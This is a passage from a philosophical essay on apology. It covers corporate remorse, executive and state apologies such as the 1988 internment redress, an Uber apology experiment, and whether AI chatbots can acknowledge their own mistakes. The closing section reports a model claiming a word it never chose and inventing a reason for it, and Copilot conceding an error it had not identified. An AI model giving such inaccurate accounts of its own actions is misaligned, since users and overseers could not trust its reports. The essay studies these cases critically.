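Björnsson and Hess treat guilt in the same way, listing the features that usually go with it. Someone who feels guilty believes that she is to blame for something bad because it came from her ill will or lack of regard. She keeps her attention on this, feels sad and regretful, and may be angry with herself. She is disposed to express all this, to tolerate treatment that would otherwise be disrespectful, to compensate the victim and to change her ways. Björnsson and Hess then ask whether moral responsibility requires any feature that a company cannot have.

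In version C, the company could have most of them. It could find in an internal inquiry that it had been careless with the woman's money. It could keep the matter on the board's agenda until someone had dealt with it, tell her what it found even though this invites criticism, pay her, and change how it checks account numbers. If it did these things because it had judged itself at fault, it would have functional remorse, a state that functions as remorse whether or not anyone feels anything.

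The obvious objection is that guilt has to be felt. Mitchell Haney, whom LeBar quotes, complains that the functional account leaves out what it is like to have an emotion. Björnsson and Hess can largely concede this, because they claim only that companies can have whatever guilt contributes to moral responsibility, not guilt in the full human sense. Consciousness may matter because it brings information together and makes it available for decisions, but a company can do this by circulating reports among its managers and board. Once a company can do everything that responsibility requires, they think the feeling itself adds nothing to its responsibility. They admit that some readers will see this conclusion as a reason to reject functional accounts of moral agency.

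This reply works better for blame than for apology. We hold a careless driver responsible without knowing how bad he feels. But people who have been wronged often want the wrongdoer to feel bad, and a change of policy does not give them that. A company with functional remorse can therefore meet the minimum standard for an apology and much of Smith's list, but it cannot supply the sorrow and guilt that Smith includes under emotions.

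Functional remorse also offers an answer to Wringe's question about sincerity. According to *Corporate Sincerity*, a company's statement or action is sincere when the values it is meant to express actually guide it. The account also covers companies accused of reputation washing, which do the right thing but perhaps only for their image. It suggests looking at what a company does when regret and profit would lead it to act differently. If the company in version C searches its records for other misread numbers and repays customers who never complained, it probably means what it wrote to her. If it repays only those who threaten to sue, it probably doesn't. A recipient can rarely observe this, and certainly not on the day the letter arrives.

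### Executives who feel remorse for the company

Another approach is to look for the missing feeling in the company's people, and Wringe describes several versions of it. Margaret Gilbert holds that people can jointly commit to feeling something "as a body", which entitles them to rebuke any member who deviates. Hans Bernhard Schmid starts from cases such as the excitement an audience shares at a concert. Neither model fits a large company very well, since most of its employees will never hear of the woman or her deposit.

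Cohen prefers a version in which some members' feelings can count as the company's. At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Calhoun turned to face the crash victims' families and appeared to show remorse, which Cohen regards as at least part of Boeing's remorse. Other facts could defeat this claim. Calhoun might have been secretly delighted by the deaths, most shareholders might have been indifferent to safety, or factory workers might have been betting on how many passengers would die. The families could not have seen any of this at the hearing. Cohen concedes that a full analysis would be complex, and he does not say how much indifference, or whose, would defeat the claim.

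LeBar examines a case in which the executives' feelings seem to have mattered a great deal. James T. Murphy was one of several hundred American prisoners of war whom Mitsubishi forced to work in its Osarizawa copper mine in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had two hours of heat a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador offered a "heartfelt apology" to many people, including prisoners of war. Murphy and many of the other former prisoners who had gathered to hear it turned their backs and left. In July 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy privately in Los Angeles. They apologized specifically for depriving the prisoners of food, water, medical treatment and sanitation, then stood and bowed to him from the waist. Murphy said afterwards that it was "almost embarrassing", because he had not expected so much feeling.

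LeBar uses the case to raise a problem for what he calls relational accounts of morality. On these accounts, a wrongdoer is accountable to the victim, and the two hold each other accountable through reactive attitudes, such as resentment, guilt and forgiveness. Many people who accept such an account also believe that corporations are full members of the moral community in their own right, and that full members must be capable of the whole range of reactive attitudes. But in Los Angeles it was the executives who showed contrition. If Mitsubishi itself cannot be contrite, one of these two beliefs must be false.

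LeBar does not want to give up either. He fears that if we made companies second-class members because they lack feeling, someone could extend the argument to human beings with similar incapacities. He also thinks we could not explain why the meeting mattered if we dropped the requirement of reactive attitudes. He doubts that functional remorse is enough, because he finds it hard to imagine a functional equivalent of what the executives did in that room. He does not think the executives felt something on Mitsubishi's behalf either, as the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen might feel embarrassed for her husband if he slipped and fell. Tollefsen can imagine being in her husband's position, but Mitsubishi has no point of view for anyone to imagine.

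LeBar takes his own tentative solution from Peter French, who began the modern debate about corporate moral agency. Under a company's internal rules, certain acts by its officers already count as the company's acts. French suggests that, under those rules, certain expressions of attitude by employees might likewise count as the company's attitudes. On LeBar's version, the executives' remorse counted as Mitsubishi's because Mitsubishi had endorsed it through its normal procedures. A company can then be a full member of the moral community, but only with the help of people, who can feel emotions that it cannot.

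The case proves less about feeling than LeBar suggests, because the 2009 and 2015 apologies differed in several ways. In 2009 a government representative addressed a large, vaguely defined group, while in 2015 the company that had used the prisoners' labor addressed one of them and named what it had done. These differences might have produced much of Murphy's response even if the executives had been less emotional.

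It is also unclear whether the executives felt remorse, which is painful regret for a wrong one regards as one's own. They had joined Mitsubishi long after the war. One of them, Hikari Kimura, spoke of a "pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being", which sounds more like a decent person's reaction to terrible facts. A rule can make an officer's signature count as the company's because one person can sign for another, but it is much less clear that a rule can turn an executive's compassion into a company's remorse. A simpler explanation is that the executives' emotion gave Murphy good evidence that people with authority in the company understood what it had done to him.

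Mitsubishi was willing to apologize only if it could be sure beforehand that Murphy would accept. This counts against the apology, regardless of what anyone felt, because it took away Murphy's freedom to refuse. Helmreich thinks an apologizer must leave the victim that freedom.

### Judging a chief executive's apology

Koehn asks what makes a corporate apology good, setting aside what companies can feel. Koehn holds that such an apology aims to restore trust between a company and the people it has harmed. A good one therefore gives its audience reason to trust the company, even if some never will. Koehn lists eight elements of a good apology, most of them with examples of executives who got them right or wrong.

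| Element | Koehn's illustration |
|---|---|
| Name the wrong | Lee Iacocca of Chrysler, whose dealers had disconnected odometers, driven the cars and sold them as new, called the practice "a lousy idea" |
| Take responsibility | Reed Hastings of Netflix admitted that he had made an offensive joke about Americans |
| Apologize promptly | The head of the power company TEPCO waited six weeks after the Fukushima nuclear disaster |
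| Convey a just and prudent character | TEPCO had earlier falsified plant records, so the public doubted whatever its chief executive said |
| Choose a fitting setting | Akio Toyoda of Toyota discussed the quality of his company's cars and then left in an Audi |
| Appear in person | A letter or text message persuades less, because the audience wants to see the speaker's bearing |
| Show empathy | Tony Hayward of BP said he would like his life back after an accident that killed eleven men |
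| Follow through | Lloyd Blankfein of Goldman Sachs said his firm had taken part in things that were "clearly wrong", but named no remedy |

Koehn deliberately leaves out remorse. People normally feel remorse only for what they did, and the chief executive may have had nothing to do with the wrong. Koehn also thinks a company cannot feel remorse because it has no body. When two Domino's Pizza employees put bodily fluids on pizzas and posted a video of it, the company's chief executive, Patrick Doyle, said their actions "sickened" him. He expressed anger rather than remorse, and a study of viewers' reactions found that their trust in him rose sharply at that moment.

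Some of these criteria suit public scandals better than everyday wrongs. Nobody would expect a chief executive to visit the woman in version C about $150, and a prompt, specific letter would serve her better. Koehn's treatment of responsibility also needs clarifying. When Bob Eckert, the head of Mattel, learned that suppliers had used lead paint on its toys, he ordered recalls and took responsibility for preventing a repetition, but not for causing the problem. Koehn finds this sensible, partly because executives reasonably fear lawsuits. But a contractor hired to repair someone else's bad plumbing also takes responsibility for the future, without apologizing. Koehn says elsewhere that anyone who admits a deed but refuses all blame has not apologized. The two points are compatible if the executive accepts blame on the company's behalf without claiming personal guilt, which is the least an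 apology requires.

A skilled speaker can also fake much of the list. Koehn requires only that the audience perceive empathy, since nobody can see into the speaker's mind. An executive with good advisers could name the wrong, choose a suitable setting and look serious in a single morning. Following through is harder to fake because it takes months and costs money, so it is probably the most informative element for anyone judging a corporate apology.

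Smith warns of a different danger, that individual wrongdoers may use collective contrition to obscure their personal blame. Koehn writes that "when everyone is responsible, no one is," and gives the example of Chuck Prince of Citigroup. In 2010 Prince told the commission investigating the financial crisis that he was sorry that his management team, "starting with me, like so many others", had not foreseen the collapse of the market. He did not mention anything specific that he or Citigroup had done.

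This danger is not a reason to reject corporate apologies. According to LeBar, List and Pettit hold that we can blame both a company and individuals within it, so blaming one does not replace blaming the other. If a manager in version C had received reports of misread account numbers and ignored them, the company's letter would not settle what he owes. The woman might reasonably ask who made the decision, and be suspicious if the company answers only with "we" and names no one.

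Blankfein also said that his industry was responsible, which raises a further difficulty because an industry is not a company. Wringe discusses groups that do wrong without being agents. He uses the story, now known to be largely false, that Kitty Genovese's neighbors ignored her murder, but imagines that she survived. Each neighbor could have apologized for his own part, but none had the standing to apologize for the group. Wringe thinks she might forgive each of them and still reasonably resent what they failed to do together. The neighbors might solve the problem by forming a body with a spokesperson.

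Suppose that Wringe hires four musicians, who do not know each other, to play a string quartet for a friend's birthday. None of them turns up, and each apologizes. Cohen doubts that Wringe would have anything left to resent. It would be odd for him to demand a further apology from the quartet, which never existed. Cohen's answer is convincing for the musicians, though he notes that climate change has a different structure, because very many parties each contribute a little to it. In either case, an executive who apologizes for a whole industry without its authority has not committed anyone else to anything.

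### Apologies to Uber riders

Companies send many apologies, and economists have measured the effects of some of them. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers in six of the company's largest markets, all in the United States, over several months in 2017. Customers entered the experiment after a ride that arrived much later than the app had estimated. The threshold for lateness varied by city but was generally 10 to 15 minutes, chosen to select the latest 5% of trips. The researchers then tracked each customer's use of Uber for 84 days.

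They divided the riders into eight groups by combining four message conditions with either a $5 coupon or none. One condition had no apology. The other three had a basic apology ("Oh no! Your trip took longer than we estimated"), an apology that admitted the error ("We know our estimate was off"), or an apology that made a commitment ("We're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on"). The emails went out an hour after the ride. Average spending over the first week did not differ significantly among the three apologies, so the table combines them. Spending is what riders paid after using any coupons.

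| What the rider received | Average spending in the next 7 days | Share who took another trip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $45.42 | 67.4% |
| Coupon only | $45.74 | 68.0% |
| Apology only | $45.75 | 67.2% |
| Apology and coupon | $45.65 | 67.9% |

These raw averages are very close together, but clearer differences appeared when Halperin and colleagues adjusted for riders' past use of Uber and for the place and time of the ride. An apology alone had no reliable effect on spending in the first week. By the end of the 84 days, riders who had received only an apology were spending 0.6% to 1.4% less than riders who had received nothing, depending on the wording. The coupon raised spending by about 1.5% in the first week, whether it came alone or with the basic apology. Some of the groups that received a coupon with an apology were still spending about 1% more after twelve weeks.

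In a separate comparison of similar riders, the researchers estimated that a very late trip reduces a customer's later spending by 5% to 10%. Even the best response recovered only a small part of that loss.

The coupon seems to have worked partly as amends. The same $5 had a larger effect after a bad ride than at a random time, so the discount alone does not explain how riders responded. Halperin and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of signals. If apologizing costs nothing, a bad company will do it as readily as a good one, so customers learn nothing from the apology. A company that pays to apologize gives them some reason to think it values the relationship.

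Some riders in the commitment groups had a second or third late trip, and the researchers sent a subset of them up to two further apologies. These repeated apologies made matters worse than fewer apologies would have, particularly when they included a promise to do better. The researchers attribute this to customers treating an apology as a promise and holding the company to a higher standard afterwards. This fits the idea that reform is part of a full apology, since a company that keeps apologizing for late rides has evidently not fixed the problem.

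Some caution is warranted because John List, one of the researchers, was Uber's chief economist when the team completed the research, and two others worked as economists at Uber. However, the research contract ruled out prior review by any party. The experiment also concerned small grievances against a single company. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) later published the study in *The Economic Journal* with the same title and main conclusions.

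The experiment is good evidence about what customers do, but it cannot show whether any of the apologies was genuine. Chance largely determined which riders received which email, so whatever regret Uber had and whatever it intended to do about its estimates were the same for all the groups. Differences in their spending therefore cannot reflect differences in sincerity. The researchers also could not observe riders' beliefs. A rider who used the coupon may have thought Uber was truly sorry, or may just have wanted a cheaper trip.

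Judging by the sample lines, Uber's basic message only reported that the trip had been slow, and even the message that admitted an error did not describe it as a wrong. Perhaps that was appropriate, since a traffic jam may be nobody's fault. But these messages are close to rote apologies, so we can't infer from their failure to win customers back how riders would have responded if Uber had explained why its estimate was wrong, accepted the blame and said what it would change.

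## Whether states can apologize

A company that apologizes for a misread account number is usually writing to the person it harmed about something its current staff did. States often apologize, or refuse to apologize, for much older wrongs. In March 2019 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, announced that he had asked the king of Spain and the pope to apologize for the abuse of indigenous Mexicans during the Spanish conquest. As *Collective State Apologies and Moral (Il)Legitimacy* recounts, the Spanish government replied that nobody can judge events of 500 years ago by today's standards. A Mexican columnist, Sergio Sarmiento, argued that the Spaniards who had stayed at home were not responsible for the conquest.

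If Spain had apologized, nobody giving or receiving the apology would have been alive during the conquest. Even when the wrong is more recent, a head of government speaks for millions of citizens who did nothing wrong, including some who immigrated long afterwards. Many may not want their country to apologize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all recent collective apologies have been controversial, and that some scholars think the lack of consensus rules such apologies out. That seems too strong, because governments sign treaties and go to war over the objections of many citizens, and we still say that the country did it. Disagreement matters more because it can indicate whether the next government will stand by the apology.

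### Regretting the history that produced us

In *The apology paradox* (2000), the philosopher Janna Thompson described a problem that especially affects apologies for old injustices. To apologize sincerely for an injustice, we must regret it, which seems to mean that we would prefer it not to have happened. But if European settlers had never dispossessed Aboriginal Australians, Australia's later history would have been so different that almost nobody now living there would have been born. Most of these people are glad to be alive, so it seems that they cannot sincerely prefer a history without the injustice, and therefore cannot sincerely apologize for it.

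Thompson's own solution, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Apology Paradox* (2019), is to change what the apologizers regret. They regret that they owe their existence to their ancestors' injustices, and would prefer a possible world in which they existed without those injustices. A person can be glad to be alive and sorry about how it came about. But many descendants of the victims also owe their existence to the injustice. A descendant of enslaved Africans could express the same regret without apologizing. Thompson's solution therefore explains how the regret can be sincere, but not what makes it an apology.

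*The apology paradox and the non-identity problem* (Levy 2002) compares the paradox with a puzzle that Derek Parfit raised about future people. Suppose a government adopts a wasteful energy policy, which changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. Two centuries later, the people living with the damage cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Yet the policy still seems wrong. Levy argues that both puzzles come from looking at an act from two points in time at once, and that the right evaluation depends on which point we take. Presumably we can then say that the settlers should not have acted as they did, even though we are now attached to the people who exist as a result.

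The same difficulty can arise between two individuals. A man who deceived his first wife, left her and had a daughter with someone else cannot honestly wish that none of it had happened, because then his daughter would not have been born. He can still tell his first wife that he deceived her, that it was wrong and that he is to blame, and he need not say that he would do it again. Most people would accept that as an apology, although it lacks what Smith calls categorical regret, which includes wishing the deed undone. The paradox may show that some apologies for old injustices cannot be categorical, but it doesn't show that apologizing for those injustices is impossible.

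It also applies less widely than it may seem to. When the United States apologized in 1988 for interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War, Americans older than about 46 had been born before the internment began, so they did not owe their existence to it. The United States also existed before the internment and did not owe its existence to it either.

### Taxpayers and shareholders

Kushner (2019), in *The Problem of Coercion in State Apologies*, assumes that groups can apologize but argues that states are in a worse position to do so than companies. An apology should admit responsibility only on behalf of those who are actually responsible. When a state apologizes on behalf of its people, it implicates citizens whom it forces to support it. Those who refuse to pay tax face fines and eventually prison, so most citizens have no acceptable alternative to paying. Kushner concludes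 that taxation is coercive and needs a justification, not that it is unjust. Coercion reduces responsibility. For example, if I miss lunch with a friend because someone threatened to kill me if I left the house, I owe my friend an explanation but not an apology.

Federal taxes paid for the internment, which cost about $158 million at the time. Kushner imagines a citizen called Anne who speaks out against it in 1944, urges others to do the same and writes to her representatives. She still pays her taxes, because going to prison would not stop the internment. An apology on behalf of the people includes Anne, and Kushner thinks even one such innocent citizen makes it deficient, though not worthless. Kushner has found no official American apology that avoids this problem. By contrast, BP's shareholders could have sold their shares, and Catholics who learned of sexual abuse by priests could have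 stopped giving money to the Church.

One objection is that citizens share responsibility for what their state does, whether or not they are coerced. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, even if their part made no difference. Iris Marion Young holds that those who participate in unjust institutions share a responsibility to change them. Kushner finds such views largely convincing but replies that they assume voluntary participation. Another objection is that citizens of a legitimate state have consented to its acts. Kushner answers that consenting to be governed does not mean consenting to injustice.

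Companies differ from states here, but less than it first appears. Kushner concedes that most BP shareholders probably could not have known that there would be an oil spill, so an apology on their behalf might be deficient too.

The larger difficulty is Kushner's reading of the words "on behalf of the people", which more naturally identify whom Congress represents than whom it blames. About two-thirds of the internees were American citizens, so if the phrase meant that every citizen was to blame, Congress would absurdly have been blaming the internees for their own internment. Similarly, a captain who apologizes on behalf of a team for a violent match is not accusing a reserve who did not play. Kushner argues that the phrase is not empty rhetoric, since legislators choose the words of a statute carefully, but Congress could have meant it seriously without blaming everyone it represents.

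Kushner also points out that the guilty individuals can still apologize for themselves. But President Roosevelt, who ordered the internment, died in 1945, and the guards and contractors were each responsible for only a small part of it. The political philosopher Anna Stilz, whom Kushner quotes, calls this gap a "responsibility shortfall". It is a good reason to want the state to answer for the internment as a whole.

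### Speaking for a continuing institution

Some theorists therefore distinguish a state's apology from a personal one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what we can call the representation view, on which an authorized speaker accepts responsibility on behalf of an institution that outlasts its members. *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice* (Bennett 2026) makes a similar point about European governments and slavery. If today's governments are sufficiently continuous with those of earlier centuries, they are still bound by the obligations those governments incurred, just as they are still bound by old treaties.

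The view separates responsibility from guilt. A government that has done nothing wrong can still admit that its country did, that the country's culture made the wrong possible, and that people still suffer from it. It can also promise that the wrong will not happen again. Smith's rule that a wrongdoer must apologize without a proxy cannot apply to states, because someone must always deliver a state's apology for it. That person needs authority that the group recognizes. *Collective State Apologies and Moral (Il)Legitimacy* proposes that democratically elected leaders, at least, have it.

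On this view the speaker may feel remorse but does not have to. According to the encyclopedia entry, we should measure the sincerity of a collective apology by "what follows from the act", such as changed practices, compensation or memorials. The entry also summarizes Danielle Celermajer's account, which gives emotion a more public role. In it, a community ritually expresses shame for its past, considers how that past affects the present, and commits itself to bringing its practices into line with its ideals. Presumably the ritual can express the community's shame even if the prime minister reading the speech feels little.

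In 2017 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, apologized in Newfoundland and Labrador for the abuse of Indigenous children at boarding schools there. He spoke of shame, and his government paid about 50 million Canadian dollars to some 900 former students. On the representation view, we should look at the payment rather than the prime minister's expression. But the payment settled a class-action lawsuit, so it might show only that the government expected to lose in court.

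A country may have meant its apology even if a later government breaks the country's word by closing a memorial or canceling a program. What the country does after apologizing is therefore better understood as evidence of sincerity than as sincerity itself. The same is true of a company's conduct, which is an outsider's only evidence of its functional remorse.

### Words in place of redistribution

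Skeptics reply that the representation view makes apologizing too easy, because a speaker who did nothing wrong and need not feel anything gives up almost nothing by saying the words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics regard official apologies as a "smoke screen" for avoiding responsibility. Others call them "sentimental politics", a way for governments to make people feel better without redistributing anything. Politicians can also look virtuous and win votes by condemning predecessors who lived by different standards.

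Bennett answers that amends are part of the apology. His example is Bryson, a young man who gets drunk with friends one night, keeps a neighborhood awake and tramples its gardens. A few days later he climbs onto a table in the pub, admits what he did and offers to work in anyone's garden. He has no money, and he does not know exactly whom he wronged. If nobody comes forward, he says, he will trim the hedges along the field. Bennett calls this penance, meaning burdensome work that a wrongdoer does for the victims' benefit to disown the wrong. It is not compensation, because the residents have already mended their fences and Bryson cannot give them back their sleep.

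Bennett thinks European governments are in a similar position. The Caribbean Community's reparations commission asks them first for a full and formal apology for slavery, and then for debt cancellation, development support and help for people who want to resettle in Africa. Bennett reads the later demands as continuing the apology. A government can owe such measures even if no one can calculate what slavery cost each descendant, and even if some of those who benefit are not descendants of victims.

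This does not prevent a government from offering words alone, but it gives the skeptics a reason to call the result a poor apology instead of rejecting official apologies altogether. Aid without an apology would also be inadequate, as an unexplained $150 credit would be in version C.

Bennett says that amends belong to an apology when they express the apologizer's apologetic attitude, but he doesn't say who has that attitude when the apologizer is a government.

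### The American apology for internment

In February 1942 President Roosevelt signed an executive order under which the government removed more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes and held them in camps without trial. On August 10, 1988, President Reagan signed the Civil Liberties Act, in which Congress apologized for the removal and detention. GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* contains the statement of Congress, and Digital History's *Civil Liberties Act of 1988* contains the statute's list of purposes.

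| Condition | How the 1988 Act met it |
|---|---|
| Admitting the deed | Congress named the evacuation, relocation and internment, and relied on a commission's findings |
| Admitting that it was wrong | Congress called it "a grave injustice" with no adequate security reason, caused largely by "racial prejudice, wartime hysteria, and a failure of political leadership" |
| Accepting responsibility | Congress apologized "on behalf of the Nation" for violating the internees' basic rights |
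| Remorse | The statement contains no expression of guilt or sorrow |
| Reform | The Act provided for a public education fund, to help prevent anything similar |
| Amends | The Act provided $20,000 for each eligible survivor and asked for a review of related criminal convictions, with a view to pardons |

Congress's admissions about the internment are unusually clear. Congress described the harm in some detail, including lost education and job training, and conceded that the victims had not received appropriate compensation. It did not call the internment an understandable wartime mistake or offer only regret for any hardship it might have caused.

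The payments began in October 1990, when a senior Justice Department official was due to hand six survivors their checks and a letter of apology from President George H. W. Bush, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World War II Internees to Hear 'We Apologize'* (1990). A congressional research report, *Redress for Japanese Americans Under the Civil Liberties Act of 1988*, had estimated 65,000 survivors, which proved too low. In 1992 Congress raised the fund from $1.25 billion to $1.65 billion, enough for another 20,000 payments, and made more groups eligible, as a timeline by California State University, Sacramento shows. By the time the program closed in February 1999, the government had paid $20,000 each to 82,219 people, a total of more than $1.6 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Ten Year Program to Compensate Japanese Americans Interned During World War II* (1999). The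 department said it had accounted for almost 99% of possible claimants.

The 1992 increase is probably the best evidence that the apology was sincere, because Congress voted for another $400 million after the United States had already received whatever credit it was going to get for apologizing.

The redress had serious gaps, however. About half of those interned had died before the Act became law, and their families received nothing. The government had also deported people of Japanese ancestry from Latin America and interned them in the United States, and most of them did not qualify for the full sum. Four of them sued in 1996, and in a settlement the government promised $5,000 and a letter of apology to each person who qualified. The fund ran out after 145 payments, with almost 400 qualified people still waiting. The Densho Encyclopedia reports that Japanese American groups almost uniformly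 praised the staff who ran the program, but critics faulted the program for turning away some groups who seemed to deserve redress.

Reform was the weakest element. Educating the public may make another internment less likely, but it does not stop a future government from ordering one.

Some members of Congress opposed the payments for a different reason. Representative Norman Shumway agreed that the country had done a serious wrong but did not think $20,000 was "the right answer", the Los Angeles Times reported in *$20,000, Apology Voted for WWII Japanese Internees*. No sum could compensate someone for years in a camp, so the money makes more sense as Bennett's kind of penance, which does not have to equal the loss.

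The Act also deals with the Aleuts, whom the government moved from their Alaskan islands to temporary camps where many fell ill and died. Congress admitted that the United States had failed to care for them or adequately compensate them for lost property, and the Act provided for restitution. The passage on the Aleuts never uses the word "apologizes", but it still comes very close to meeting the minimum standard for an apology. An Aleut who read both passages might well wonder, though, why Congress left the word out.

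### The Senate's apology for slavery

In 2008 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a resolution apologizing to African Americans for slavery and for Jim Crow, the racial segregation that followed it. The House also expressed a commitment to "rectify the lingering consequences". The Senate passed its own resolution in 2009, which provided no compensation and included a disclaimer that nothing in it "authorizes or supports any claim against the United States". *Collective State Apologies and Moral (Il)Legitimacy* cites the philosopher Rodney Roberts, who observes that the chamber was nearly empty when the Senate considered the resolution and that hardly anyone told African Americans about it.

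The disclaimer also said that the resolution did not settle any claim, so African Americans, who received no money, gave up no claims. By contrast, an internment survivor who accepted the $20,000 gave up all claims against the United States arising from the internment, according to Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015).

The Senate may understandably have feared unlimited liability. Nobody who had been enslaved in the United States was still alive in 2009, so Congress could not have paid survivors as it had paid the internees. But many people who had lived under Jim Crow were alive, and Congress could have paid them voluntarily without conceding that anyone had a legal claim. Instead, the Senate called on "all people of the United States" to work against racial prejudice, which assigned the work of reform to everyone, including the people it was apologizing to.

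The skeptics' complaint applies much better to this resolution than to the 1988 Act. Both contain an apology, but only the Act committed the government to anything costly.

### What a speaker without feelings must supply

If the representation view is right, someone who feels nothing can deliver a state's apology, but only if the state has authorized them to speak for it. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War, wrote in his memoirs, decades after leaving office, that "we were wrong, terribly wrong". Kushner reads this as an apology on behalf of himself and perhaps a few colleagues, but not the United States, despite McNamara's evident remorse.

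The speaker must also be able to bind the institution, or have the backing of someone who can. A US president can promise compensation in a speech, but Congress has to provide the money. Even the 1988 Act only authorized payments, and survivors had to wait for Congress to appropriate the funds.

After a state apologizes, officials have to follow through, often long after the speaker has left office. Reagan signed the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, Bush's letter accompanied the first checks, and the program closed under Clinton. Survivors who received checks did not need to know how any of the three presidents felt about the internment of Japanese Americans.

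The same requirements would apply if the company in version C had its agent send the woman an apology. The company would have to authorize the agent to admit fault, treat any refund the agent promised as a debt, and correct the error that made the agent misread the account number. The agent would not need to feel anything, but the apology would be the company's rather than the agent's.

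## Whether an AI system can acknowledge what it did

The agent in version C misread the number, so even if it only delivers the company's apology, we can also ask whether it could acknowledge the mistake on its own behalf. To do so, it would have to mean something by its words, refer to itself when it wrote "I", and get the facts right. A recording that plays "I misread your account number" to every caller does none of these things, even if the words happen to be true for some callers.

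### Meaning something by the words

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies. They mean chatbots built on large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Part of their argument concerns moral agency. The linguistic part starts from a common view that someone who sincerely asserts something must believe it and intend to communicate it. Magnus and colleagues hold that chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. They quote Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent". On this view, a chatbot cannot assert that it misread a number, so it cannot apologize for the mistake.

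Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, defend the middle position that chatbots are capable of "proto-assertion", which is less than full assertion but more than making a noise. They point out that some chatbots' training arguably gives their sentences the function of informing people. Chatbots also switch between stating, asking, warning and storytelling, and they often defend a statement when challenged or withdraw it when shown that it is wrong. Critics doubt that chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, can track what a listener thinks, or are answerable to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne reply that these capacities come in degrees. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day, with only a partial grasp of what she is doing, though they think chatbots have different strengths and weaknesses from a toddler's.

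Williams and Bayne's evidence about belief comes from experiments on the models' internal activity. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found patterns in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false, so the patterns affected what the models wrote. Todd and colleagues (2023) found internal states that represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish, and could trigger or interrupt the task by altering them. Williams and Bayne regard such states as somewhat like beliefs and intentions, but do not claim that they are actual beliefs and intentions.

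The objection about norms is harder to answer. The philosophers Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker can assert only if listeners can sanction it for speaking falsely, and that they can do so only if losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it. Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots are partly sanctionable, because we judge them by our norms and some of them respond to correction, and that this is enough for proto-assertion. But the thermometer also responds to correction, so the case for chatbots has to rest mainly on their other capacities.

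Magnus and colleagues are "less sanguine" about this work. The experiments make it hard to maintain that language models have no model of the world. But to acknowledge a misreading, an agent needs a state that represents what it did on that occasion, and its message has to come from that state. Evidence that a model represents general facts does not show that a given "I misread the number" expresses anything the model represents as true.

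Magnus and colleagues also argue that even if chatbots can assert, an apology is performative, and a chatbot might lack the agency and social standing to perform it. They are right that asserting is not enough. In Helmreich's example, Jack told Jill everything she asked and still had not apologized. But Jack did admit the deed, and admitting it is the part of an apology most like an ordinary assertion.

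Some performative acts depend mainly on authority, so they don't always demand more of a speaker's mind than assertions do. Williams and Bayne discuss a case from Green and Michel in which an AI system issues traffic fines for a police department. The driver has to pay regardless of what the system believes, because the department stands behind it. Williams and Bayne doubt that this model covers general-purpose chatbots, since nobody has endorsed in advance everything they write. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's words, but someone who chooses the words makes their own claims about what the other person thinks, and so needs beliefs after all. If the company in version C let its agent compose the account of the misreading, the agent would be choosing the words. The company's authorization would determine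 who was bound by the message, but not whether the agent meant anything by it.

### Referring to itself

The last step in the linguistic argument is that even a chatbot with beliefs would lack first-person ones. Its training text is full of the word "I", but Magnus and colleagues argue that repeating other people's "I" does not give a system beliefs about itself. If someone tells you "I am angry", you conclude that he is angry, not that you are.

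To acknowledge an act, an agent has to recognize that it was the one who did it. A man might read in the local paper that a red van hit a parked car, and think the driver should own up, without realizing that he was the driver. He has a true belief about the right person, but he cannot acknowledge anything until he realizes that he is that person. An AI agent could likewise process a log in which "the agent" misread a number, and write an accurate sentence about it, without connecting the log to itself. It is also unclear whether the agent's "I" would refer to the underlying model, which may be serving thousands of other customers, or to the particular run that handled the customer's payment. But "I misread your number" is false if it comes from a separate customer-service program that never handled the payment.

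Some evidence on whether a model can recognize its own actions comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal activity before the forced reply. The model now accepted the word as its own more often. Adding a random word's pattern had a smaller effect, and adding the "bread" pattern only after the forced reply had no similar effect.

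The model was therefore doing more than rereading the conversation and guessing. Its answer depended partly on what had been happening inside it before the word appeared, which gives it a limited way to tell its own words from words that someone has put in its mouth. This is some evidence against the view that a chatbot's "I" is only an echo. But the experiment also shows how easily the ability fails. The model had never chosen "bread", yet it claimed the word and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may be quite simple, such as a check on how likely the word was given the earlier activity. (Lindsey calls the share of replies that disown the word the "apology rate", although "that was an accident" is closer to an excuse.)

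### Apologies that follow the complaint

Accuracy is easier to test than meaning or self-reference. In October 2024, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by writing that one of its recent answers had been wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that", asked what the topic had been, and offered to "make sure I provide the correct information this time". Magnus and colleagues give this as an example of a chatbot apology that responds to the specific complaint. Asking about the topic was sensible, but the conversation contained no earlier answer for Copilot to check, and by saying "this time" it conceded an error it had not identified. Copilot would presumably have given much the same reply to a user who had invented the loss.

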